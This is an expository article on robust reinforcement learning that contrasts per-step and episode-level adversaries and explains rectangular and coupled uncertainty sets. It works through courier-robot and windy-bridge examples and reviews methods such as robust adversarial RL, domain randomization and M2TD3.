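# Per-Step and Episode-Level Perturbations in Robust Reinforcement Learning

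## Background: training agents against disturbed environments

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, it learns behaviour that collects a lot of reward. Robust reinforcement learning adds the requirement that this behaviour still work when the surroundings differ from those of training, for example when a robot carries a heavier load than its designers assumed or the floor is wet. Researchers usually pursue this by deliberately disturbing the environment in training, in testing or in both. They call the source of the disturbances an adversary, an imaginary opponent that picks the disturbances that reduce the agent's reward most. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) traces the idea to work in the 1970s on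 decision problems with imprecisely known parameters, and dates its modern form to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

### The decision problem

Most of this work uses a mathematical model called the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each move from one state to the next, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities $P(s,a,s')$, the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

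A courier robot carries parcels from a dock to a door on the far side of a building. At the dock it has two actions, to pass the building on the left or on the right. On every trip exactly one side is sheltered from the wind, the left with probability $p$ and the right with probability $1-p$. If the robot takes the sheltered side, it reaches the door. Otherwise the wind pushes it off the path. Either way, the next step brings it back to the dock. The three states are the dock, the door and off the path, and the robot earns a reward of 1 each time it leaves the door and 0 otherwise. This example has the same structure as a worked example in Grand-Clément's notes, with the wind and the numbers below added to make it concrete.

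A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In general, it can depend on the whole history of states and actions, and it may randomise. A stationary policy uses only the current state. When the transition probabilities are known and there are finitely many states and actions, there is always an optimal policy that is stationary and does not randomise. This guarantee does not hold in general when the transition probabilities are uncertain.

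The return of a policy $\pi$ is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\,\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the move made at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible outcomes when the agent follows $\pi$ and the transition probabilities are $P$. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and a larger $\gamma$ gives distant rewards more weight. The value function $v(s)$ is the same expectation for an agent that starts in state $s$. For the courier, let $q$ be the probability that a trip succeeds, and let $v$ be the value of starting at the dock. One step after leaving the dock, the robot is at the door with probability $q$ and collects 1. After two steps it is back at the dock with the same expected future reward as before. So $v=\gamma q+\gamma^2 v$, which gives $v=\gamma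 q/(1-\gamma^2)$, or about $4.74\,q$ if $\gamma=0.9$. This is an example of the Bellman equation, which writes the value of a state as the expected reward of the next move plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Standard algorithms find optimal policies by solving this equation.

Suppose the designers measured $p=0.9$. Then always going left has a return of 4.26 and always going right has a return of 0.47, so the trained robot goes left.

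### Why a trained policy fails elsewhere

The environment with $p=0.9$ is the courier's nominal environment, the undisturbed one its designers had in mind. If the same robot is installed at a site where $p=0.3$, its model is wrong. Always going left, the optimal policy under that model, earns 1.42 at the new site, while going right would earn 3.32.

This is a constant problem in robotics, because most training takes place in simulators, where crashes do no damage and thousands of copies can run at once. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) catalogue the differences between simulators and real robots. Mass, inertia, friction and aerodynamic coefficients are hard to measure, and they change as parts wear. Many simulators assume motors deliver torque instantly, but real motors lag. Simulators rarely model batteries, whose voltage drops under load, reducing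 the available torque. Simulated sensor noise is often Gaussian with a fixed variance, whereas real noise depends on motion, temperature and lighting. Training can make the mismatch worse, since a policy may score well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies.

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulator and the real environment, from the performance gap, which is the difference in the same policy's return between them. Only the performance gap has to be small. A policy can transfer well from a crude simulator if the simulator's errors hardly affect it, and robust training aims to produce such policies.

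Policies can also disappoint for a purely statistical reason. An optimiser that works from estimated probabilities tends to select a policy whose return it has overestimated. Ou and Bi, following the decision-analysis literature, call this the optimizer's curse, and add that in sequential problems the error persists over the whole planning period. It is hard to tell by inspection how much a small error in the probabilities will change the return. For a stationary policy, the value function is $(I-\gamma L)^{-1}r$, where $L$ holds the transition probabilities between states under that policy. Because of the matrix inverse, every entry of $L$ can affect the value of every state. Good performance under the estimated probabilities is therefore, as Grand-Clément argues, weak evidence of good performance under others, even nearby ones.

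### Dynamics, observations and actions

A disturbance can affect the environment's dynamics, the agent's observations or its actions. A change in the dynamics alters where the agent ends up, as when the wind shifts, the payload is heavier or someone shoves the robot. A disturbed observation gives the robot a wrong reading of its position without moving it. A disturbed action differs from the one the controller chose, for example when worn steering doesn't carry out a left turn as commanded. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test suite of more than sixty tasks in which an experimenter can disrupt the observed state and reward, the actions, or the environment itself. It reports significant deficiencies in every existing algorithm tested, both standard and robust.

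The distinction affects what an adversary can know. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* that an attack on observations comes before the agent chooses its action and so cannot depend on it, whereas an attack on the dynamics can exploit the action just taken. Disturbed actions need little separate theory because they can be treated as changes in the dynamics. If worn steering sometimes turns a left into a right, for example, the probabilities of the next state given the command "left" have changed. False observations are harder to treat this way, because they also keep the agent from knowing its own state. The mathematics of robust decision processes deals mainly with uncertain dynamics, where the argument over how often an adversary may act is clearest.

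### Planning for the worst and planning for the average

A designer who cannot pin down the transition probabilities can at least say which ones are plausible. The uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ collects them. Grand-Clément's first example contains every set of probabilities within $\epsilon$ of the estimate, with $\epsilon$ adjusted for each transition to the number of times anyone has observed it. The worst-case objective is then

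$$\sup_{\pi}\ \inf_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ R(\pi,P)$$

The inner part is the worst-case return of one policy, meaning its lowest return anywhere in the set. The outer part picks the policy with the highest worst-case return. Grand-Clément describes the usual reading as a game in which the designer chooses a policy and an adversary, sometimes called Nature, chooses the probabilities. In this basic version, the adversary fixes the probabilities once, before the process starts, while the policy can respond to everything that happens along the way.

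Domain randomization, the most common alternative in robotics, maximizes the average return across environments instead of the minimum. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on damping vibrations in vehicle drivetrains, represents the environments as a family of decision processes $\mathcal{M}(\xi)$, one for each value of the uncertain physical parameters $\xi$. Each training episode, meaning one run of the task from start to reset, uses a randomly drawn member of the family, and the policy's score is its expected return over the whole family. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) notes that drawing a new environment for each episode distinguishes domain randomization from its predecessors, which fixed their sample of environments at the outset.

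The two objectives can select different policies from the same set of environments. Suppose the courier's $p$ can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, with all values weighted equally in the average, and consider three policies that keep no record of past trips.

| Policy | Return at $p=0.9$ | Return at $p=0.3$ | Average return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 4.26 | 1.42 | 2.84 | 1.42 |
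| Always right | 0.47 | 3.32 | 1.89 | 0.47 |
| Coin flip | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.37 |

Average-case training produces the "always left" policy, which does poorly at the unlucky sites, while worst-case training produces the coin flip. No policy can guarantee more than 2.37, because the set includes $p=0.5$, where either side succeeds half the time. But at the nominal site, the coin-flipping robot gets 1.89 less than the 4.26 it could have had.

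Aljalbout and colleagues credit domain randomization with some of the field's best-known results, including dexterous manipulation and champion-level drone racing. In a smaller example, *GzDRL* (Haridevan, Kang and Shan, 2026) trained a simulated four-rotor drone to balance an inverted pendulum. One policy learned with fixed physical parameters. For the other, the simulator rescaled mass, inertia and motor time constants by up to 10 per cent either way, drawing new values every ten episodes. On 1,000 test episodes with randomised parameters, the fixed-parameter policy scored 440 ± 176 and the randomised one 643 ± 232. If the ± figures are standard deviations across episodes, the gap between the averages is far too large to be sampling noise, though scores for single episodes overlap a great deal. During training the randomised policy scored lower, 398 against 428, which Haridevan and colleagues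 attribute to more conservative learning. These averages don't show how either policy performs on the least favourable drone in the range.

Averaging can also lead to excess caution. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained across widely different dynamics may favour actions that are safe over the whole range, and so behave conservatively even on the nominal robot. It recommends measuring what one can and randomising only what remains uncertain. It also warns that implausible combinations of parameters can teach the agent the wrong lessons, and that randomisation gives no guarantee under conditions far from those in training.

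Worst-case training with neural networks usually uses a second learner as the adversary. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, the second learner applies disturbing forces to the robot and receives the negative of the robot's reward. The strength of these disturbances must be tuned carefully. Schott and colleagues observe that their effects compound along a trajectory, and that the agent may never succeed, and so have nothing to learn from, if they are too strong, but gains no robustness if they are too weak.

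### How often the adversary may choose

Unlike the adversary in the worst-case objective above, Pinto's is a per-step adversary, which pushes at every time step in response to the state the robot has just reached. Grand-Clément's Nature and the random draw in domain randomization set the environment once and don't change it afterward. An adversary restricted in this way is an episode-level adversary.

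The difference is large for the courier. Let an episode be one long working day. An episode-level adversary fixes $p$ in the morning, and the coin flip guarantees 2.37 whatever value it picks. Now suppose the adversary can reset $p$ on every trip, after the robot has committed to a side. It sets $p=0.3$ whenever the robot goes left and $p=0.9$ whenever the robot goes right, so a trip succeeds with probability 0.3 or 0.1 respectively. The coin flip is now worse than always going left, and the best guarantee drops to 1.42. Both values of $p$ were already in the uncertainty set, but the adversary can now combine them within one episode. Theorists call an uncertainty set rectangular if it allows this. The adversary needs to know the chosen side in this example. If it reset $p$ on every trip without that knowledge, it could not push the coin-flipper below 2.37. Per-trip changes also affect the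 value of memory. A robot that records which side was sheltered on earlier trips can learn to favour that side while $p$ stays fixed, but the record may be misleading once $p$ can change between trips.

Schott and colleagues compare per-step adversaries with disturbances fixed for an episode in an appendix to their paper, which proposes limiting how much an attack may reduce the agent's return. They write that per-step adversaries give strong worst-case robustness but can be excessively pessimistic, and may drive the agent into regions from which it cannot recover. Disturbances fixed for an episode, they say, "often preserve solvability more readily" but may miss weaknesses that appear only when an attacker can time its moves. These claims summarize earlier literature and need support from other evidence, because the paper's experiments disturb only the observations of a simulated running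 robot and do not compare the two kinds of adversary. The claims are also hedged ("can be", "often", "may") without stating the conditions under which they hold. This leaves open how the frequency of the adversary's choices affects the agent's caution, whether the task can still be solved, and which weaknesses a test will detect.

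## What separates a per-step adversary from an episode-level one

An adversary that reset the wind on every trip, without knowing which side the courier robot had taken, did not lower the coin flip's guarantee of 2.37. The guarantee fell to 1.42 only when the adversary also knew the side. So "per-step" and "episode-level" differ in more than how often the adversary acts. Each label combines three assumptions that a designer can make separately.

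Per-step and episode-level adversaries differ in their assumptions about commitment, information and coupling. An adversary may commit to a disturbance before the episode or choose again as the episode unfolds. When it chooses, it may know the current state, the action the agent has just taken, the whole history, or none of these. Its choices may also be coupled across states. A robot's mass is the same wherever the robot stands, so an adversary that picks the mass fixes the dynamics at every state at once, while an adversary that pushes the robot can push differently at each state. The usual per-step adversary has the most freedom in all three respects and the usual episode-level adversary has the least, but many combinations lie between them.

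Both kinds of adversary know the agent's policy. In *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002), the decision maker picks a policy, then the adversary observes it and picks the probabilities that minimise the decision maker's reward. The adversary doesn't know the outcomes of the policy's random choices in advance, so randomising can protect an agent even when the adversary knows its policy.

### Rectangular and coupled sets

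Whether choices are coupled depends on the uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$. Write $P(s,a)$ for the distribution of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(s)$ for the list of these distributions over all actions available in $s$. Let $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ be the collection of every $P(s,a)$ that some member of $\mathcal{P}$ produces, and $\mathcal{P}_s$ the collection of every $P(s)$. The set is sa-rectangular if

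$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$$

and s-rectangular if

$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s}\mathcal{P}_{s}$$

In an sa-rectangular set, the adversary can choose the transition distribution for each state-action pair independently. In an s-rectangular set, its choices are independent across states, but the distributions for different actions in the same state may depend on each other. Every sa-rectangular set is therefore also s-rectangular. A coupled set is neither, because a choice at one state restricts the choices at others.

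The courier example shows where the name "rectangular" comes from. If the wind gives the left side a success probability of $p$, it gives the right side $1-p$, so the possible pairs form a line segment from (0.3, 0.7) to (0.9, 0.1). The set is s-rectangular because the dock is the only state with uncertain dynamics. It is not sa-rectangular. An sa-rectangular set would contain the whole rectangle around that segment, including the corner (0.3, 0.1), and no single wind makes both sides that bad. The adversary that set the wind after seeing the robot's choice reached this corner, which lowered the guarantee to 1.42. If the robot also served a second building in the same wind, the set would be coupled, since the same $p$ would apply at both docks.

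Filling in the rectangle gives the rectangular hull, the smallest rectangular set that contains the original. Each definition of rectangularity has its own hull. The courier's sa-rectangular hull is the full rectangle, while its s-rectangular hull is the original segment.

*On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a shop's inventory. Each day the shop places an order, and tomorrow's stock is today's stock plus the order minus the day's demand, but never below zero. Wang and colleagues consider it natural to let the adversary's demand depend on the stock level but not on the order, which makes the set s-rectangular. Under sa-rectangularity, the adversary may choose a different demand for each order, so it can set low demand when the order is large and high demand when it is small.

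Suppose the shop can order only 2 or 8 crates a day, demand is also 2 or 8, each crate short or left over costs the shop 1, and leftovers are thrown away at night. An adversary that responds to the order can always choose the other number, so the shop loses 6 every day. If demand cannot depend on the order, the shop can choose its order by coin flip and lose 3 a day on average, whatever the adversary does.

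### The static and dynamic models

Iyengar took the term "rectangularity" from work in economics by Epstein and Schneider and made it central to robust planning. In Iyengar's account it is a form of independence: the distribution the adversary picks for one state-action pair at one time does not limit what it may pick later. The independence runs over time as well as over states. This allows an adversary's version of the Bellman equation, with a separate minimum for each state and action:

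$$v(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\bigr]$$

For the courier with its sa-rectangular hull, the minimum is 0.3 on the left side and 0.1 on the right, so the robot goes left and the equation again gives 1.42.

Iyengar cautioned that such an adversary "is not always appropriate" and considered the assumption particularly troublesome in problems without a final step. If such a problem has finitely many states, the agent must keep returning to states it has already visited, and the adversary may act differently on each visit.

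The journal version, Iyengar (2005), is usually cited for the names of these cases. In the dynamic model, the adversary may change the transition probabilities at every step. In the static model, it picks one member of the uncertainty set, which then stays fixed throughout. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, observe that most robust methods based on neural networks build on the dynamic model, although practitioners usually want protection against an environment that differs from the simulator but stays fixed.

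Calling an adversary "static" means that it commits to one member of the uncertainty set, but doesn't specify whether the perturbations in different states are coupled. If the set is rectangular, that one member can contain a different harmful perturbation for every state.

Wang and colleagues divide adversaries more finely, by how much of the past their rule may use. A history-dependent adversary may use everything that has happened. A Markov adversary uses the time, the current state and, where the set permits, the current action. A time-homogeneous adversary applies one unchanging rule, which matches Iyengar's static model. A designer who thinks the real site is a Markov decision process with different probabilities needs only the time-homogeneous adversary. The history-dependent adversary suits sites with hidden variables. For example, if a motor runs weaker when hot and the robot has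 no thermometer, the effect of a command depends on how hard the robot has been driving. The per-step adversary then stands in for the variables missing from the state description.

### Three adversaries that choose at every step

Grand-Clément separates per-step adversaries by what they know when they choose. Let $g_t$ be the history up to and including the previous action, and let $\kappa_t$ be the adversary's rule at step $t$, which returns a distribution for the next state. The three models differ in the constraint on this rule:

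$$\text{Model 1 (after state and action):}\quad \kappa_t(g_t,s_t,a_t)\in\mathcal{P}_{s_t,a_t}$$

$$\text{Model 2 (after state, before action):}\quad \bigl(\kappa_t(g_t,s_t,a)\bigr)_{a}\in\mathcal{P}_{s_t}$$

$$\text{Model 3 (before state):}\quad \bigl(\kappa_t(g_t,s,a)\bigr)_{s,a}\in\mathcal{P}$$

In Model 1, the adversary sees the agent's state and action, then chooses any distribution possible for that pair. In Model 2, it sees only the state and must choose distributions for all actions together. In Model 3, it must choose an entire member of $\mathcal{P}$ before it sees the state. The adversary in each model can do everything it could do in the next, so Model 1 is the harshest.

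The constraint for Model 1 depends on the original set only through the collections $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$, so a coupled set and its sa-rectangular hull give this adversary the same options. The same holds for Model 2 and the s-rectangular hull. Coupling can therefore lose its effect when the adversary has enough information. For example, a designer may specify that a cart has one unknown mass, but if the adversary can choose the mass at every step after seeing the state, the cart can be heavy on every climb and light on every descent.

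Model 3 preserves the coupling within each step, but an adversary that cannot see the state may still do great damage. One of Grand-Clément's examples has two states and a single action. One set of probabilities sends the agent to the first state from anywhere, the other sends it to the second, and the adversary may also mix them. The agent starts in the first state and earns 1 whenever it stays in the same state. With $\gamma=0.9$, an adversary that must use the same mixture throughout cannot reduce the return below about 4.99, out of a possible 10. An adversary that can choose again at each step alternates between the two sets of probabilities, so the agent changes state every time and earns 0. This adversary doesn't need to see the state, because its last choice determined where the agent went.

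If the set is already rectangular, withholding information from the adversary changes little. Grand-Clément proves that Models 2 and 3 coincide for s-rectangular sets and that all three models coincide for sa-rectangular ones. This is because a rectangular set lets the adversary submit a complete plan, with a separate response for every state or every state-action pair, which works as well as observing the state or action before responding.

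### A windy bridge

Schott and colleagues use the example of a narrow bridge to explain how an attack at the wrong moment can make a task impossible. A numerical version of this example separates the effects of commitment, information and coupling.

The bridge is ten cells long. On each cell, wind blows from the left or the right, and the agent falls unless it leans into the wind. It feels the wind only after it has leaned. The reward is 1 for reaching the far side and 0 for falling. The uncertainty set has two members, wind from the left on every cell and wind from the right on every cell, so it is coupled.

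If the adversary picks the wind after each lean, the agent always falls on the first cell. If the adversary must pick before each lean but can choose again on every cell, an agent that leans to either side with equal probability survives each cell with probability 1/2, and all ten with probability $(1/2)^{10}=1/1024$. No other policy guarantees more, because the adversary knows the policy and can send the wind from the side the agent is less likely to lean towards.

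If the wind is fixed but unknown, the agent still has to guess which way to lean on the first cell. If it survives, it knows the direction and can lean the same way on the other nine cells, so it crosses with probability 1/2. It needs memory to do this, because an agent that randomises on each cell without recalling earlier ones is back to a 1/1024 chance, even though the wind never changes. If the agent feels the fixed wind once on safe ground before stepping onto the bridge, it survives with certainty.

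The table adds the two hulls of the bridge's uncertainty set. The s-rectangular hull lets each cell have its own wind. The sa-rectangular hull also lets the wind on a cell depend on the lean.

| What the set allows | Adversary fixes everything before the crossing | Adversary chooses before each lean | Adversary chooses after each lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction for the whole bridge | 1/2 | 1/1024 | 0 |
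| A direction for each cell | 1/1024 | 1/1024 | 0 |
| A direction for each cell and each lean | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the column headed "Adversary fixes everything before the crossing", the guarantee still drops from 1/2 to 1/1024 to 0 as the coupling between cells loosens. When each cell has a separate wind, the agent learns nothing about the second cell by surviving the first. Because it visits each cell only once, ten winds fixed in advance are as bad for it as ten chosen along the way. Fixing the disturbance for a whole episode therefore protects the agent only if the disturbance in one state constrains the disturbance in others. Feeling the wind on safe ground helps only when a single fixed wind direction applies to the whole bridge, in which case it raises the guarantee from 1/2 to 1.

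If we add a sheltered detour that always succeeds but earns only 0.6 because it is longer, the agent should take it against either per-step adversary, since crossing the bridge is worth 0 or 1/1024. It should also take the detour against a fixed but unknown wind, where crossing is worth 0.5. It should cross the bridge only if it can observe the fixed wind beforehand, which gives a return of 1.

Replacing a per-step adversary with an episode-level one thus leaves the best route unchanged here, but an early clue about the wind changes it. This result depends on the detour's value. If the detour earned 0.4, the bridge would be the better route under a fixed wind even without the clue, while the detour would still be better under a wind chosen afresh at each step. Because the detour is available, none of these adversaries can push the return below 0.6. Two of them could otherwise reduce it to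 almost zero.

### Classifying existing methods

The per-step adversary in Pinto's robust adversarial reinforcement learning comes closest to Model 2, because Zouitine and colleagues write its disturbance as a function of the current state. In their example, an adversary applies a two-dimensional force to the foot of a one-legged robot moving in a plane. The push at one state doesn't restrict the push at another, so the adversary can shove the foot forward on one step and backward on the next, which a fixed error in the robot's mass would not do.

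The trained adversary may still be weaker than the one in the theory. The agent and the adversary both improve in small steps, and Zouitine and colleagues warn that such training can converge to points that do not solve the underlying game. They cite Vinitsky and colleagues (2020), who train the agent against a population of adversaries, partly to avoid this.

Active domain randomization, which Mehta and colleagues published in 2020, is harder to classify. Schott and colleagues describe it as a search for the "worst-case global parametrization" of the environment and contrast it with sa-rectangular attacks. Zouitine and colleagues cite it as an application of domain randomization, which targets the average return. The two descriptions differ on whether the method prepares the agent for the worst parameters or for a spread of them, but neither suggests that the parameters change from step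 to step or from state to state. The method therefore belongs with the episode-level adversaries on commitment and coupling, though "adversary" may be too strong a word for whatever picks the parameters. Schott and colleagues also point out that, with the global approach, the environments that a few shared parameters can produce generally do not form a convex set, which makes the worst one harder to find.

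The original paper on M2TD3 (Max-Min Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient) sets out a static problem, although Zouitine and colleagues write that the method "solves the dynamic problem". In *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022) assume a simulator with adjustable parameters $\omega$, and a real environment that matches some unknown value of $\omega$ "fixed during an episode". The value may differ between episodes. Their examples are mass-produced robot arms that vary slightly from unit to unit, and an arm that ages too slowly for the change to matter within one episode. They explicitly contrast this with a model in which $\omega$ varies during an episode.

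The algorithm follows the assumption. At the start of each training episode it draws a value of $\omega$ and keeps it until the episode ends. One neural network, the actor, chooses actions by a rule $\mu(s)$. Another, the critic, estimates the return of an action under a given $\omega$, and learns to satisfy

$$Q(s,a,\omega)=r_\omega(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q(s',\mu(s'),\omega)\bigr]$$

where $s'$ is the next state under $\omega$. The same $\omega$ stands on both sides, so the critic values an action as if the present disturbance will last. In the robust Bellman equation given earlier, the adversary takes a new minimum at each state.

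M2TD3 also keeps several candidates for the worst $\omega$. It repeatedly takes a batch of stored states, finds the candidate with the lowest average value over the batch, and updates that candidate to lower the average and the actor to raise it. With a single candidate, the actor might become robust near one bad $\omega$ and stay fragile elsewhere. For the same reason, the algorithm replaces any candidate that gets too close to another or is rarely the worst.

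Zouitine and colleagues write the adversary in M2TD3 as a function of the state, which would let it choose a different $\omega$ in each state. In Tanabe and colleagues' own description of M2TD3, each candidate is a list of parameter values that doesn't take the state as input, and one candidate is used for the whole batch. M2TD3 is therefore episode-level in both commitment and coupling. This also weakens Zouitine and colleagues' claim that, to their knowledge, their own method is the only one that tackles the static model directly, because Tanabe and colleagues had set out to solve a static problem two years earlier.

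The "dynamic" label is partly defensible. M2TD3 trains stationary policies, and for stationary policies and sa-rectangular uncertainty sets, the static and dynamic problems have the same solution. But parameters that govern the whole simulator at once generally produce a coupled set, where that equivalence can fail.

M2TD3 solves its static problem only approximately. The stored states come from episodes under many values of $\omega$, so the average over a batch is not quite the return under the candidate being tested. Tanabe and colleagues note that the two agree if training concentrates on that candidate.

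The actor also cannot take advantage of a disturbance that stays fixed, because it is deterministic and has no memory. On the bridge, if it observed only its current cell, it would start every crossing with the same lean, and a fixed wind from the other side would topple it every time.

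## Why per-step adversaries make policies pessimistic

The courier robot now has to take a parcel to a neighbouring building, due west, and return on a battery that holds 10 units of charge. In still air, each leg uses 4 units. A west wind of strength $w$ adds $w$ units to the leg out and saves $w$ units on the leg home. A negative $w$ means an east wind. The uncertainty set contains every steady wind from $w=-1$ to $w=1$. The robot can instead take a covered passage, which uses 9 units for the round trip in any weather. Its reward is the charge left when it gets home.

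If the wind is the same both ways, the outdoor route leaves $10-(4+w)-(4-w)=2$ units of charge, whatever $w$ is, and the passage leaves 1. The outdoor route is therefore better in every environment in the set. But a per-step adversary can send a west wind on the way out and an east wind on the way home. Each leg then uses 5 units, and the robot arrives with an empty battery. A robot that plans against this adversary takes the passage, and gives up one unit of charge on every trip in every environment it can meet. Its policy is pessimistic in the strict sense that it guards against a combination of disturbances that does not occur.

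The general argument against per-step adversaries depends on four premises. First, an adversary that chooses afresh after seeing each state and action can produce any environment in the rectangular hull of the uncertainty set. Second, if the set is coupled, its hull includes environments that no single parameter value produces, such as a headwind in both directions. Third, the minimum return over the hull is no higher than the minimum over the original set. Fourth, real disturbances are often coupled, so the agent will never meet the added environments. If all four premises hold, the per-step worst case is too low, and a policy that maximises it prepares for environments that cannot occur.

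A coupled set is by definition smaller than its hull, so the minimum over the hull is no higher than the minimum over the coupled set. The two minima can be equal, in which case using the hull does not lower the guarantee. Whether a disturbance is coupled depends on the site and on the designer's data. Even when the guarantee is lower, the policy is not necessarily more cautious.

### The robust Bellman equation

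The robust Bellman equation given earlier, with its separate minimum for each state and action, applies to sa-rectangular sets. For s-rectangular sets, where the agent may gain by randomising, it becomes

$$v(s)=\max_{\pi_s}\ \min_{P_s\in\mathcal{P}_s}\ \sum_a \pi_s(a)\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\bigr]$$

where $\pi_s(a)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. If the set is s-rectangular, closed and convex, Grand-Clément proves that the solution is the highest worst-case return any policy can guarantee, including policies with memory.

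Robust value iteration solves the equation by starting from any guess $v$ and repeatedly replacing it with the right-hand side evaluated at $v$. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma=0.9$ about 22 passes are enough to cut it to a tenth.

Suppose one pass for the original courier, who chooses between the left and right sides of a building, starts with a guessed value of 1 for the door and 0 for both the dock and off the path. The left side succeeds with probability $p$, which lies between 0.3 and 0.9, so its worst case is $0.9\times0.3=0.27$. The right side succeeds with probability $1-p$, so its worst case is $0.9\times0.1=0.09$. Under the sa-rectangular hull, the dock's new value is the larger of the two, 0.27. If $p$ must be the same for both sides, choosing a side by coin flip succeeds half the time whatever the adversary does, and the new value is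 $0.9\times0.5=0.45$. Further passes raise these values to the guarantees of 1.42 and 2.37 found earlier.

On the round trip, the same procedure gives the wrong answer because it chooses the wind for each leg independently. Value iteration works backwards, so it starts with the return leg. From the neighbouring building with charge $c$, the worst wind is an east wind, which leaves the robot with $c-5$. From the dock, the worst wind is a west wind, and the robot reaches the neighbouring building with 5 units. The outdoor route therefore gets a value of 0.

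This happens with any coupled set. *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) proves that for a fixed stationary policy, the solution of the equation is the worst-case return over the rectangular hull, even if the original set is not rectangular. Taking separate minima for each state gives the s-rectangular hull, and taking them for each state-action pair gives the sa-rectangular hull. The sa-rectangular value is never higher than the s-rectangular value, and neither is higher than the true worst case.

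### Decoupling, and not change over time, causes the loss

The adversary in the round trip changes the wind between legs, which makes it tempting to blame the change. Iyengar proved that under rectangularity the main results of ordinary dynamic programming have robust counterparts, and one result in this family, usually cited as his Lemma 3.3, shows that the blame lies elsewhere. For a stationary policy $\pi$ and a rectangular set $\mathcal{P}$, the static and dynamic worst cases coincide:

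$$\inf_{(P_0,P_1,\ldots)}R\bigl(\pi,(P_0,P_1,\ldots)\bigr)=\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,P)$$

On the left, the adversary picks a new member of $\mathcal{P}$ at every step based on the history so far, while on the right it picks one member and keeps it throughout.

The proof fixes the agent's stationary policy, which leaves the adversary with a Markov decision process of its own. Its states are the agent's states, its actions in state $s$ are the members of $\mathcal{P}_s$, and its reward is the negative of the agent's expected reward. Discounted Markov decision processes have optimal policies that are stationary and deterministic. For the adversary, such a policy picks one member of $\mathcal{P}_s$ for each state $s$. Because $\mathcal{P}$ is rectangular, these choices together form a single member of $\mathcal{P}$. This fixed member therefore harms the agent at least as much as any choices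 that vary from step to step.

A per-step adversary that sees the state and action can use the whole hull. Because the hull is rectangular, this adversary does exactly as much damage to a stationary policy as one that picks a single member of the hull and never changes it. The episode-level worst case on the coupled set and the per-step worst case can therefore both be reached with a fixed disturbance, and they differ only because the hull contains environments that the coupled set does not. In the round trip, if the robot goes out along one street and home along another, the harmful environment could have a permanent west wind on the first street and a permanent east wind on the second.

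Change over time still matters on a coupled set because it lets the adversary get around the coupling. In the earlier two-state example, where the agent earns 1 whenever it stays in the same state, alternating between the two sets of probabilities lowers the worst-case return from about 4.99 to 0. The alternation reproduces, step by step, a fixed environment already in the hull, in which each state always leads to the other.

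Some per-step adversaries are also weaker than the premise assumes. Only an adversary that sees both state and action gets the full sa-rectangular hull, and one that can change the wind only slowly may not reach the harmful combinations. The lemma covers only stationary policies, and a policy with memory can sometimes exploit a disturbance that stays fixed.

### One wind and two actions

The adversary lowers the return on the round trip by decoupling two states. Decoupling two actions in the same state can lower return just as much. The effect is clearest in Grand-Clément's two-action example, on which the courier problem is based, when $p$ can be anywhere from 0 to 1. With $\gamma=0.9$ as before, a policy that reaches the door with probability $q$ on every trip has a return of about $4.74\,q$.

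| Adversary's options | Probability of reaching the door | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|
| None, the robot always reaches the door | 1 | 4.74 |
| One $p$ for both sides | 1/2 | 2.37 |
| A separate worst case for each side | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, the robot's best option is again to flip a coin. In the bottom row, the adversary sets $p=0$ when the robot goes left and $p=1$ when it goes right. Resetting $p$ on every trip does not lower the guarantee by itself, so the fall from 2.37 to 0 comes entirely from letting the wind depend on the action.

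Always going left, always going right and flipping a coin all have a worst-case return of 0, so the worst-case objective gives a designer no reason to choose one of these policies over another.

With the narrower range from 0.3 to 0.9, the sa-rectangular hull selects "always left", which beats the coin flip in the nominal environment but loses to it at $p=0.3$. Surprisingly, the harsher adversary has produced a policy with less protection and a better nominal return. Hedging no longer helps because the adversary can choose the wind based on the robot's action, so the robot takes the side with the better worst case.

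So even if all four premises hold, they establish only that the guarantee is too low. The policy also becomes more cautious only if the agent has a safe alternative that the adversary can't spoil, such as the covered passage on the round trip or the detour around the windy bridge. The more the adversary lowers the value of the risky option, the more reward the agent will give up to take the safe one. Without such an alternative, a pessimistic guarantee may leave the policy unchanged or even make it less cautious.

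### Why researchers accept the hull

Rectangular sets remain popular because they are easy to compute with. For general coupled sets, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard.

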